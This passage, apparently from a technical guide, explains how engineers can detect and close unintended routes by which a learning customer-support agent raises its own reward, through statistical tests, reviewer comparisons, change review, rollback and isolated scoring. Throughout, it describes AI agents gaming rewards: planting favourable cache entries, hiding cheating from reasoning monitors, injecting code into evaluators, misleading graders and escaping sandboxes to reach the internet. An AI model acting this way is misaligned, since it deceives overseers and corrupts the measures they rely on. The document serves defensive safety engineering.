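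The shop also has to look at rewards from the conversations that use a cache entry, which may not include the one that produced it. Because many conversations may share an entry, staff could give all the entries on one topic the same label for a week and then compare topics. The number of independent examples would then be close to the number of topics, perhaps a few hundred, rather than the number of conversations.

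Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculated the sample size for a similar experiment, which assigns predictions at random and checks whether the outcomes differ. If the two groups have success rates a and b, the number of cases needed in each group at the usual 5% significance level is

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] ÷ [2(a − b)²]

This gives about 3,950 cases per group for rates of 70% and 72%. At that size, the difference would on average only just reach the threshold, so the test would miss it about half the time. Requiring four standard errors, as before, raises the number to about 16,500 per group. A shop with 50,000 conversations a day could collect both groups in less than a day, if the conversations are independent.

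If the path raises a score by 0.20 but affects only one conversation in a hundred, the average difference falls to 0.2 percentage points. The test then needs about 1.7 million conversations per group, which would take 67 days to collect. By then, staff would have changed the system many more times. Gower-Winter and Krempl call cases where the effect is too small to detect with the available samples "regions of indistinguishability".

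They found one in data from a fashion website that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. In the complete data for men's clothing, position seemed to affect clicks (p = 0.014), but the effect was tiny and clicks were very rare. With samples of 100,000, the test detected the effect only 52% of the time. The data for women's clothing showed no sign of an effect, and the test rarely gave a false alarm there.

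An earlier method tests whether a model's predictions change which cases it receives later. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, divided the possible inputs into groups, gave each group a fixed prediction for a while, and then swapped the predictions. If more inputs of some kind arrive whenever they get a certain prediction, the predictions are probably the cause. Ordinary drift detectors can show that the data have changed, but can't separate the model's influence from other causes, such as a holiday rush. In simulations without feedback, the method gave false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs. It failed on credit-card data in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class.

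Those simulations also suggest testing soon after a change, because once a deployed model had pushed its inputs into a stable pattern, there was no further movement to detect. Similarly, if the shop's agent already uses a path in every conversation, there is little variation to compare. The labels avoid this problem only because staff, not the agent, choose them.

### Actions that random variation never produces

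Noise tests only small variations on what a system already does. Randomly changing a label or the length of an answer will never write a false phone record, obtain an administrator's credential or start a message board. If only an action like these can affect the reward through a path, noise will show no effect, however many examples engineers collect. Even the cache test could miss a path if the scoring service gives no credit for "resolved" but does for an invented note about delighted customers.

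Engineers can take the unusual action themselves. For example, they could put a clearly marked false record in the import folder, see whether it reaches the outcomes table, and remove it before training. Someone has to think of a route before testing it this way, so the method works best on routes that the graph has flagged. The test can show that a route is open, but not whether training would lead an agent to use it. The unit tests of Krueger and colleagues address that question for small learners.

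When an agent acts deliberately, its written reasoning may give more warning than its behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a second model monitored a coding agent by reading its reasoning. This monitor detected much more reward hacking than one that saw only the agent's actions, even when the monitor was a weaker model than the agent. But after strong training against the monitor, agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that looked innocent.

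Jarmak points out that an operator can create the same pressure without training anything, for example by rerunning a task until the monitor raises no alarm, which selects for attempts the monitor fails to catch. The monitor's output therefore belongs in the graph, and an arrow from it to the reward or to the choice of model version is a reason for concern.

### Comparing reward with independently measured quality

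Another approach is to look for the effects of an unintended path. If the reward rises after a change and quality doesn't, the reward has become a worse measure of quality. Jarmak cites a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues that trained models against an imperfect score while tracking a better one. Both scores rose at first, so a single measurement early in training would have looked reassuring. The better score later peaked and fell while the imperfect one kept rising.

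Suppose the shop's reviewers judge 400 random conversations before a change and 400 afterwards, without seeing the scores. The figures are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring service marks as solved | 70% | 75% |
| Reviewers judge as solved | 66% | 63% |
| Unsolved cases that the service marks as solved | 32 of 136 (24%) | 64 of 148 (43%) |

The reward rose by 5 points after the change, but the gap between the service and the reviewers grew from 4 points to 12. If the service marks 4% of all conversations as unsolved that the reviewers mark as solved, both before and after the change, the 8-point increase in the gap has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. With only 100 conversations each time, the standard error would be 5.5 points, and the same increase would be weak evidence of a real difference.

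The timing of the second sample helps identify the cause. If the gap grows before the next nightly update, the model is still the same, so the change has probably altered how the service scores its answers or which conversations reach it. If the gap grows only over the following weeks, the agent may be learning to use a new path. Detecting this slower growth takes more than one sample because, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes, feedback effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. A staged rollout, which the next section discusses, would also provide a group that the change has not yet reached.

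The reviewers' judgements have to be independent of the agent in practice. If the agent can write to the records they read, it can influence both measures at once. Engineers can check for this by rerunning the graph search with the reviewers' table as the target instead of the reward.

### False alarms

A growing gap doesn't prove that the agent is exploiting anything. Jarmak lists other explanations, including reviewers whose standards have drifted, lost records and a change in the mix of tasks. To test for drift, reviewers can judge some old conversations again, mixed in with new ones. Counting the records at each step will show whether any are missing. For a changing mix of tasks, Jarmak recommends giving every version the same fixed sample and separately checking whether that sample still resembles current work. The fixed sample can't reveal a path that exists only in the live system,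 so the shop would need fresh conversations as well.

Jarmak also recommends choosing the statistic and the sample size before looking at the results, since analysts who choose afterwards may pick ones that show no problem. If staff test 50 harmless changes a week at the 5% level, they should also expect two or three false alarms. Reviewing only changes that add or remove an arrow on a route to the reward would reduce that number, but changes that act through delay or load would need a separate rule.

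Automatic detectors avoid the cost of human reviewers, but their published accuracy can be misleading. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tested six detectors on games, simulated robots and other artificial environments. One raised an alarm when the correlation between the training reward and the true objective fell by more than 0.5. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, the detectors together found 81.7% of the reward hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct.

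The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. Suppose a detector catches 82% of hacked episodes and wrongly flags 5% of the others. About 80% of its alarms are correct if one episode in five is hacked, but fewer than 2% are correct if one in 1,000 is. At the lower rate, staff would investigate about 60 innocent episodes for each hacked one they found. The researchers also knew the true objective in every environment, while the shop would have to pay reviewers to estimate it.

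There is little evidence yet from deployed agents. Jarmak built a check that compares an evaluator's scores with whether code changes survive for 30 days, and blocks publication of the results if the correlation falls too low. It has run only on test data. If a real alarm occurs, Jarmak advises finding out why the relationship weakened before adjusting any threshold. If the score has stopped measuring quality, raising the minimum score for new versions favours the ones that exploit it most.

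## Reviewing changes and designing the paths out

When staff find a path after it has opened, they have to undo whatever the agent has already learned from it. Change management gives them a chance to block the path earlier, while the change is still a request.

The US standards institute NIST (2021) divides a controlled change into nine steps. Someone requests the change, and someone records the request. Staff decide whether the change needs control at all. If it does, they analyse its effect on security, test it and take it to a board for approval. They then make the change, verify that they made it correctly and close the request.

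In a security analysis, the analyst looks for known flaws and also checks whether the change affects existing controls or other systems that depend on the altered part. For example, upgrading a database that supports auditing may stop the auditing until the upgrade finishes. The same check would help find new paths from an agent's actions to its reward, but analysts look only for side effects on security.

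The same is true of the rules for companies that sell cloud services to US federal agencies. *Configuration Management (CM)*, from FedRAMP, the programme that approves these services, reproduces the current controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. Reviewers must approve or reject changes with "explicit consideration for security and privacy impact analyses". Providers of services in the stricter classes must also test changes before finalising them, keep earlier configurations for rollback and have security and privacy representatives on the board that reviews changes. The rules clearly cover infrastructure, but the controls on change, impact analysis and access don't require anyone to check what an agent's reward depends on.

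The shop's request to let its scoring service read the response cache would do well in such a review. The access is read-only, the service already handles the same conversations, and staff can withdraw the permission with one command. A careful reviewer could answer every question on the form correctly and approve the request quickly.

Approval boards reject few changes. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, found that failed technology changes accounted for a quarter of high-severity incidents at financial firms. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes the FCA reviewed from 2019, and some had never rejected one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). The FCA questioned how effective some boards were, though a high approval rate could also mean that staff propose only sound changes. According to Pinsent Masons, 3.8% of major changes led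 to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes. Those figures cover only problems that somebody noticed and recorded, so a change that raised an agent's score without anyone noticing would probably count as a success.

### Changes that skip the analysis

Pre-approved changes, such as a supplier's security patches, don't go to the board, but staff still test and document them. According to NIST, other kinds of change are typically exempt from change control altogether. The exemptions are reasonable, since no board could discuss every new account or database row, but three of them closely match openings in the shop:

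| Typically exempt | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Updating an account | The agent's login joins the support group |
| Updating a database's contents | The agent writes verdicts in a table called "feedback" |
| Creating a user's file | The agent leaves a phone record in the import folder |

For most systems, changes like these don't alter how the software works, but they can when an agent writes data that a scoring program acts on.

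Staff can review an automatic controller's settings, but not each adjustment it makes. If an autoscaler's settings allow between 5 and 40 replicas, approving them means approving 36 possible sizes and the delays that go with each. A reviewer who checks only the usual ten replicas hasn't checked what happens to scores at either limit.

In an emergency, the repair comes first. NIST asks the board to review unscheduled changes as soon as practical afterwards. In *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Google engineers Walcer, Guliani and colleagues similarly accept bypassing standard procedures when everything is broken, and they sometimes recommend an automatic fix before anyone knows the cause. The British figures give little reason to object, since emergency changes led to incidents 1.5% of the time, slightly less than the average. The FCA thought this might reflect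 extra care.

An agent that is still training may be updated several times before anyone reviews a change. If staff repair the shop's scoring service on Friday evening and the board meets on Tuesday, the agent goes through four nightly updates before the review. Staff could pause those updates until then. Customers would still get answers from the current model, so the pause would only delay improvements by a few days.

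### A change record for the cache

A few more questions on the usual form would have caught the shop's cache change. Here is a short record with the additions in the middle:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | Let the scoring service read the response cache |
| Reason | Look up how similar answers did instead of recomputing it |
| Security and privacy | Read-only access, no new personal data |
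| Does this touch anything upstream of the reward? | Yes. The scoring service computes the reward |
| Can the agent write to it? | Yes. The agent saves answers and notes in the cache |
| Who else shares it? | All ten replicas, both versions in the live test, and later models, because entries outlast the nightly update |
| Decision | Refuse access to the agent's cache. Give the service its own store of past scores, which only the service can write to |
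| Rollout | 5% of conversations, which the training job leaves out |
| Monitoring | Compare scores with reviewers' judgements |
| Reversal | Disconnect the store, pause training, set aside scores from the trial |
| Review again when | Anyone changes the store's readers, writers, key or lifetime |

The first two added questions check the two halves of the previous section's condition for a new route. For the second, staff have to count indirect access. For example, the agent has no direct permission on the outcomes table but could reach it through the import program. Staff use the third question to identify other agents whose entries could affect the score and other models that would inherit the problem.

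The decision in the record keeps most of the saving, because the service can still reuse its own work. It also creates a new cache, so staff have to choose a safe key and lifetime. If they used the first 200 characters of a reply as the key, the fault described in the section on caches would return.

The rollout in the record is a canary. In Google's *Canarying Releases*, Walcer and colleagues define a canary as a partial, time-limited deployment that engineers evaluate before deciding whether to continue. They recommend canarying every change, partly because a caching setting that engineers had been fairly sure was harmless disabled YouTube for 13 minutes.

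An outage like YouTube's would be obvious in a canary within minutes, but a path to reward might not be. Suppose the shop had allowed the original change on 5% of its 50,000 daily conversations, and the agent planted a favourable entry in 1% of those, or 25 a day. Planting raises the average score by 0.05, and with plenty of honest conversations for comparison, it takes about 300 cases before that gain is twice its sampling error. The canary would take 12 days to collect that many. After a full rollout, the training job would have them in about 14 hours. A day without problems in the canary is therefore weak evidence that the change is safe.

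Staff could test for this exploit before the agent tries it. They could score 300 finished conversations with and without a favourable entry and compare the results before approving anything. This works only for exploits that somebody has thought of, so the canary and its comparison against reviewers' judgements are still useful for the others.

### What reversal leaves behind

Walcer and colleagues recommend a "Big Red Button", a simple action that reverts a harmful change, and testing recovery procedures before an emergency. Restoring the old configuration often restores an ordinary service's old behaviour, but with a learning agent, some of the change's effects are in the model's weights, which restoring the configuration doesn't undo.

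OpenAI's rebuild of its package repository in July 2026 is the clearest example. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on July 6 without the old message board, and agents posted the first message on a new one less than 63 hours later. OpenAI says the agents that found the new method had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed.

That timing doesn't prove that they learned the habit from the first board, because OpenAI had no otherwise identical model trained without that board. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes one way to investigate, which is to remove parts of the training data and study how the resulting behaviour changes. Investigators can do this only if the company has kept the data, so it should lock affected data away rather than delete it.

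The way training works determines what else to set aside. Each night, the shop's job calculates

new weights = update(old weights, conversations, scores)

Suppose a path opens on day 10 and staff close it at the end of day 20. Scores from those eleven days are suspect, and so is every model version from night 10 onward. Closing the path corrects how the service scores conversations from day 21, but the model handling them may still have the habit. The last version trained before the path opened is the one from night 9. Engineers can find everything else the path affected by searching forwards through the previous section's graph from the suspect scores and model versions.

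| What remains | Why restoring the settings isn't enough | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and scores | A later training run may reuse them | Mark them, then rescore or exclude them |
| Model versions since night 10 | Their weights may contain the habit | Lock them away and restore night 9 |
| Models trained on their outputs | They may have copied the habit | Trace, retest and if necessary retrain them |
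| Caches, shared prompts and memory files | Old entries may still influence agents | Save a copy for investigators, then clear them |
| Credentials within the agent's reach | A stolen copy still works | Revoke and replace them |
| Release thresholds | Inflated scores may have raised them | Recalculate them |

The release threshold is easy to forget. If planting had raised the shop's average score to 0.75, a repaired agent that scored 0.70 without planting would look like a regression. A rule that each version must match the last one's score would block the repair.

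OpenAI's response in July covered much of this list. By July 23, it reported that it had shut down all workloads using the affected family of models and locked the weights. On July 25, it stopped training and running models derived from the main one. It also moved the saved versions to restricted storage and removed the copies left in their original locations. After the first shutdown, it found another saved version in light use, which it shut down on July 29. The six days between the two shutdowns suggest how hard it can be to find every copy, even for a company that is looking for them.

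A company also needs a version old enough to restore. If the shop keeps only the last seven nightly versions, it will no longer have the one from night 9 by day 20. A weak path could take 67 days to detect, as calculated in the previous section. Keeping one version a week for six months would cover that period with 26 saved models, although restoring one might also discard up to a week of good training. FedRAMP's rules let each organisation choose how many old configurations to keep, and a number chosen for server settings may be far too small for a model that changes every night.

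Restoring night 9 also discards the useful learning from days 10 to 20. The shop could rescore the conversations from those days and train on them again, but many came from a model that was already using the path. Rescoring can't recover the conversations that a model that wasn't using the path would have had.

### Designs that remove paths

Some designs prevent a whole class of paths, so that reviewers don't have to catch each one. They can be compared on the shop's planted cache entry, using the earlier figures and assuming that the original change went ahead:

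| Design | Honest answer | Answer and planted entry | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.70 | 0.75 | Plant |
| Scoring isolated from serving | 0.70 | 0.65 | Honest |
| Separate identity for each run | 0.70 | 0.75 | Plant |
| Fixed scoring program | 0.70 | 0.75 | Plant |
| Score ignores effects through the cache | 0.70 | 0.65 | Honest |

**Isolated scoring** gives the scoring service its own storage and logins. The service receives a finished record of each conversation and reads nothing else that the agent can change. The shop has to duplicate storage and work, including the computation it hoped to save. The agent can still affect its reward through the customer, who may give up after a slow answer, and through the text of the conversation if a language model grades it.

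OpenAI's investigation offers some evidence that protecting the record helps. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to hide cheating by altering their outputs or message logs. They injected code into the evaluator's container and printed text meant to mislead the grader. OpenAI also observed attempts to alter the record of tool use, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. This evidence covers only the attempts OpenAI found, and the same models did break through other boundaries.

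**Separate identities** give each run its own login, so staff can limit what it reaches and see what it did. In the shop, separate logins would stop one conversation from writing to another's entries, but they wouldn't stop an entry from raising the score of the conversation that planted it.

They also fail if the service behind the login still has a shared place to write, as happened with OpenAI's second message board. According to OpenAI's incident timeline, the agents built it with requests that needed no login. A safer design would give all runs a read-only collection of packages that staff had assembled beforehand. Agents couldn't leave messages there, but they also couldn't install a package that nobody had anticipated.

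OpenAI is adding stronger isolation at several levels, including virtual machines for untrusted code and two independent layers of network controls. It reported in August that the wider security work had taken substantial engineering effort and delayed its research. A shop would need much less protection than a laboratory testing cyberattacks, but someone would still have to maintain each separate store and login.

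**A fixed scoring program** addresses a different problem. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with its inputs. An agent tampers with the function if it inappropriately influences either the program that computes the reward or the feedback used to train that program, and with the inputs if it inappropriately influences the information the program receives about the world.

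One approach to the first problem is current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. The agent judges its plans by the reward function it has now, not by one that might replace it. The paper's running example is an agent that pushes objects around a grid and is rewarded at each step by

diamonds in the goal area − rocks in the goal area

Delivering one diamond earns 1 per step. If the agent changed the minus sign to a plus, delivering a diamond and a rock would earn 2. But the agent judges that plan by the current function, which gives 1 − 1 = 0, so it has no reason to change the sign.

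This wouldn't help with the planted cache entry, because the agent leaves the scoring program alone and changes what the program reads. Everitt and colleagues use separate design principles for input tampering. Freezing the function also preserves any errors in it. If the shop's scoring program counts abandoned conversations as solved, a frozen copy will keep doing so until staff replace it. An agent that evaluates future outcomes with the current function could even have a reason to stop staff from replacing it, which Everitt and colleagues also class as tampering.

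**A path-specific objective** rewards the agent only for effects that occur through chosen paths. For the cache, the scoring service could ignore the real entry and use the one that an honest answer would have left. The agent would then lose 0.05 by planting an entry and gain nothing. It is hard to know what an honest answer would have left, but a copy of the cache from before the conversation is a reasonable substitute, unless the agent planted something useful in an earlier conversation.

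The customer's reaction to delay is harder to correct for, because the shop would have to estimate what each customer would have done after a normal wait. In Intercom's experiment, added delay raised the resolution rate by up to 2 percentage points, so the shop might subtract 2 points from the rate for slow conversations. If the real effect on long complaints were 5 points, the agent would still gain 3 points by answering them slowly.

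Removing the incentive should, in principle, work even if the agent is capable enough to break a barrier. Everitt and colleagues describe their designs as robust to reward tampering however capable the agent becomes. But this result depends on an accurate causal diagram, and their analysis covers what training rewards, not what the trained model comes to pursue. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI's scorer didn't contain, so designing the scorer without that check would have made no difference.

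A later infrastructure change can also undo any of these designs. In the loan experiment with Google's Gemini model, short-sighted training prevented hidden signalling until the researchers changed how they scored the first step. Staff therefore need to know which design a system relies on, and the change record should state whether the requested change weakens that design.

### Testing the boundaries again

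OpenAI concluded from its incident that establishing security guarantees once is not enough. Gaps often come from human error, from someone not realising that a system matters to security, or from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, as with the shop's three permission grants.

OpenAI advises having AI agents continually try to break the most important guarantees. For the shop, one guarantee might be that nothing the support agent writes can reach the outcomes table. A test agent with the same permissions would try to get a marked record into the table by any available route. Staff would have to keep these attempts out of the training data, because a model trained on them could learn the exploit.

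If the shop tests once a week, a gap that opens at a random moment goes undetected for three and a half days on average. In that time, the shop's agent would go through three or four nightly updates, and a system on Cursor's five-hour cycle would go through about 17. Running the test just before each update, and skipping the update if the test fails, would prevent the agent from training on scores earned through any gap the test can find.

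A failed attack is only limited evidence that a system is secure. On July 6, twelve hours after OpenAI's rebuilt repository came online, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours after those failures, agents reached the internet. A single test on the day of the repair could easily have found no way out. Repeated tests are more likely to find one, but they are less informative if the test agent is weaker than the agents it imitates or has much less time.

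### The objection to more approval

Engineers have good reason to be wary of more review. In its 2019 report, summarised in *Streamlining change approval*, the software delivery research programme DORA found that approval by an outside board or senior manager slowed delivery. It found no evidence that a more formal external process was associated with fewer failed changes. Slow approval also encourages teams to save up changes and release them together, and DORA's data supported its hypothesis that these larger releases carry more risk.

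Large releases would also make paths to reward harder to trace. If the shop released twenty changes at once and its scores rose, any one of them, or a combination, could be the cause. Delay can also make the review inaccurate. Walcer and colleagues describe a payments outage in 2022 after engineers removed a database field. The engineers had already deleted every use of the field from the code, but one slowly updated part of the live system still needed it. A reviewer who read only the latest code would have approved the removal.

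DORA's findings are limited here because a study of failed changes mostly covers faults that people notice, and it doesn't measure whether review prevents unintended paths to reward. The findings are still a strong argument against sending every change to a board, especially since DORA warns that people far from a change may not understand its implications. Someone who knows the scoring pipeline would be a better reviewer than a distant board.

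DORA also says it is a mistake to treat all changes equally, and recommends flagging high-risk changes early for extra scrutiny. Only changes upstream of the reward need the added questions. Suppose the shop makes 400 changes a week and an automatic comparison of its graph flags 12. Reviewing those 12 at half an hour each takes 6 hours, whereas reviewing all 400 would take 200. The other 388 could go through peer review and automated tests as before.

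The filter has to include settings that don't change any connection in the graph, such as autoscaler targets, timeouts, sampling rates and the order of scheduled jobs. In a system that learns from customers' reactions, this list could become long, because anything that slows an answer may affect the score. Staff could shorten it by approving safe ranges in advance. For example, they might test scores with the autoscaler's target between 55% and 65%, then allow changes within that range without further review. Raising the target to 85% would need a new test.
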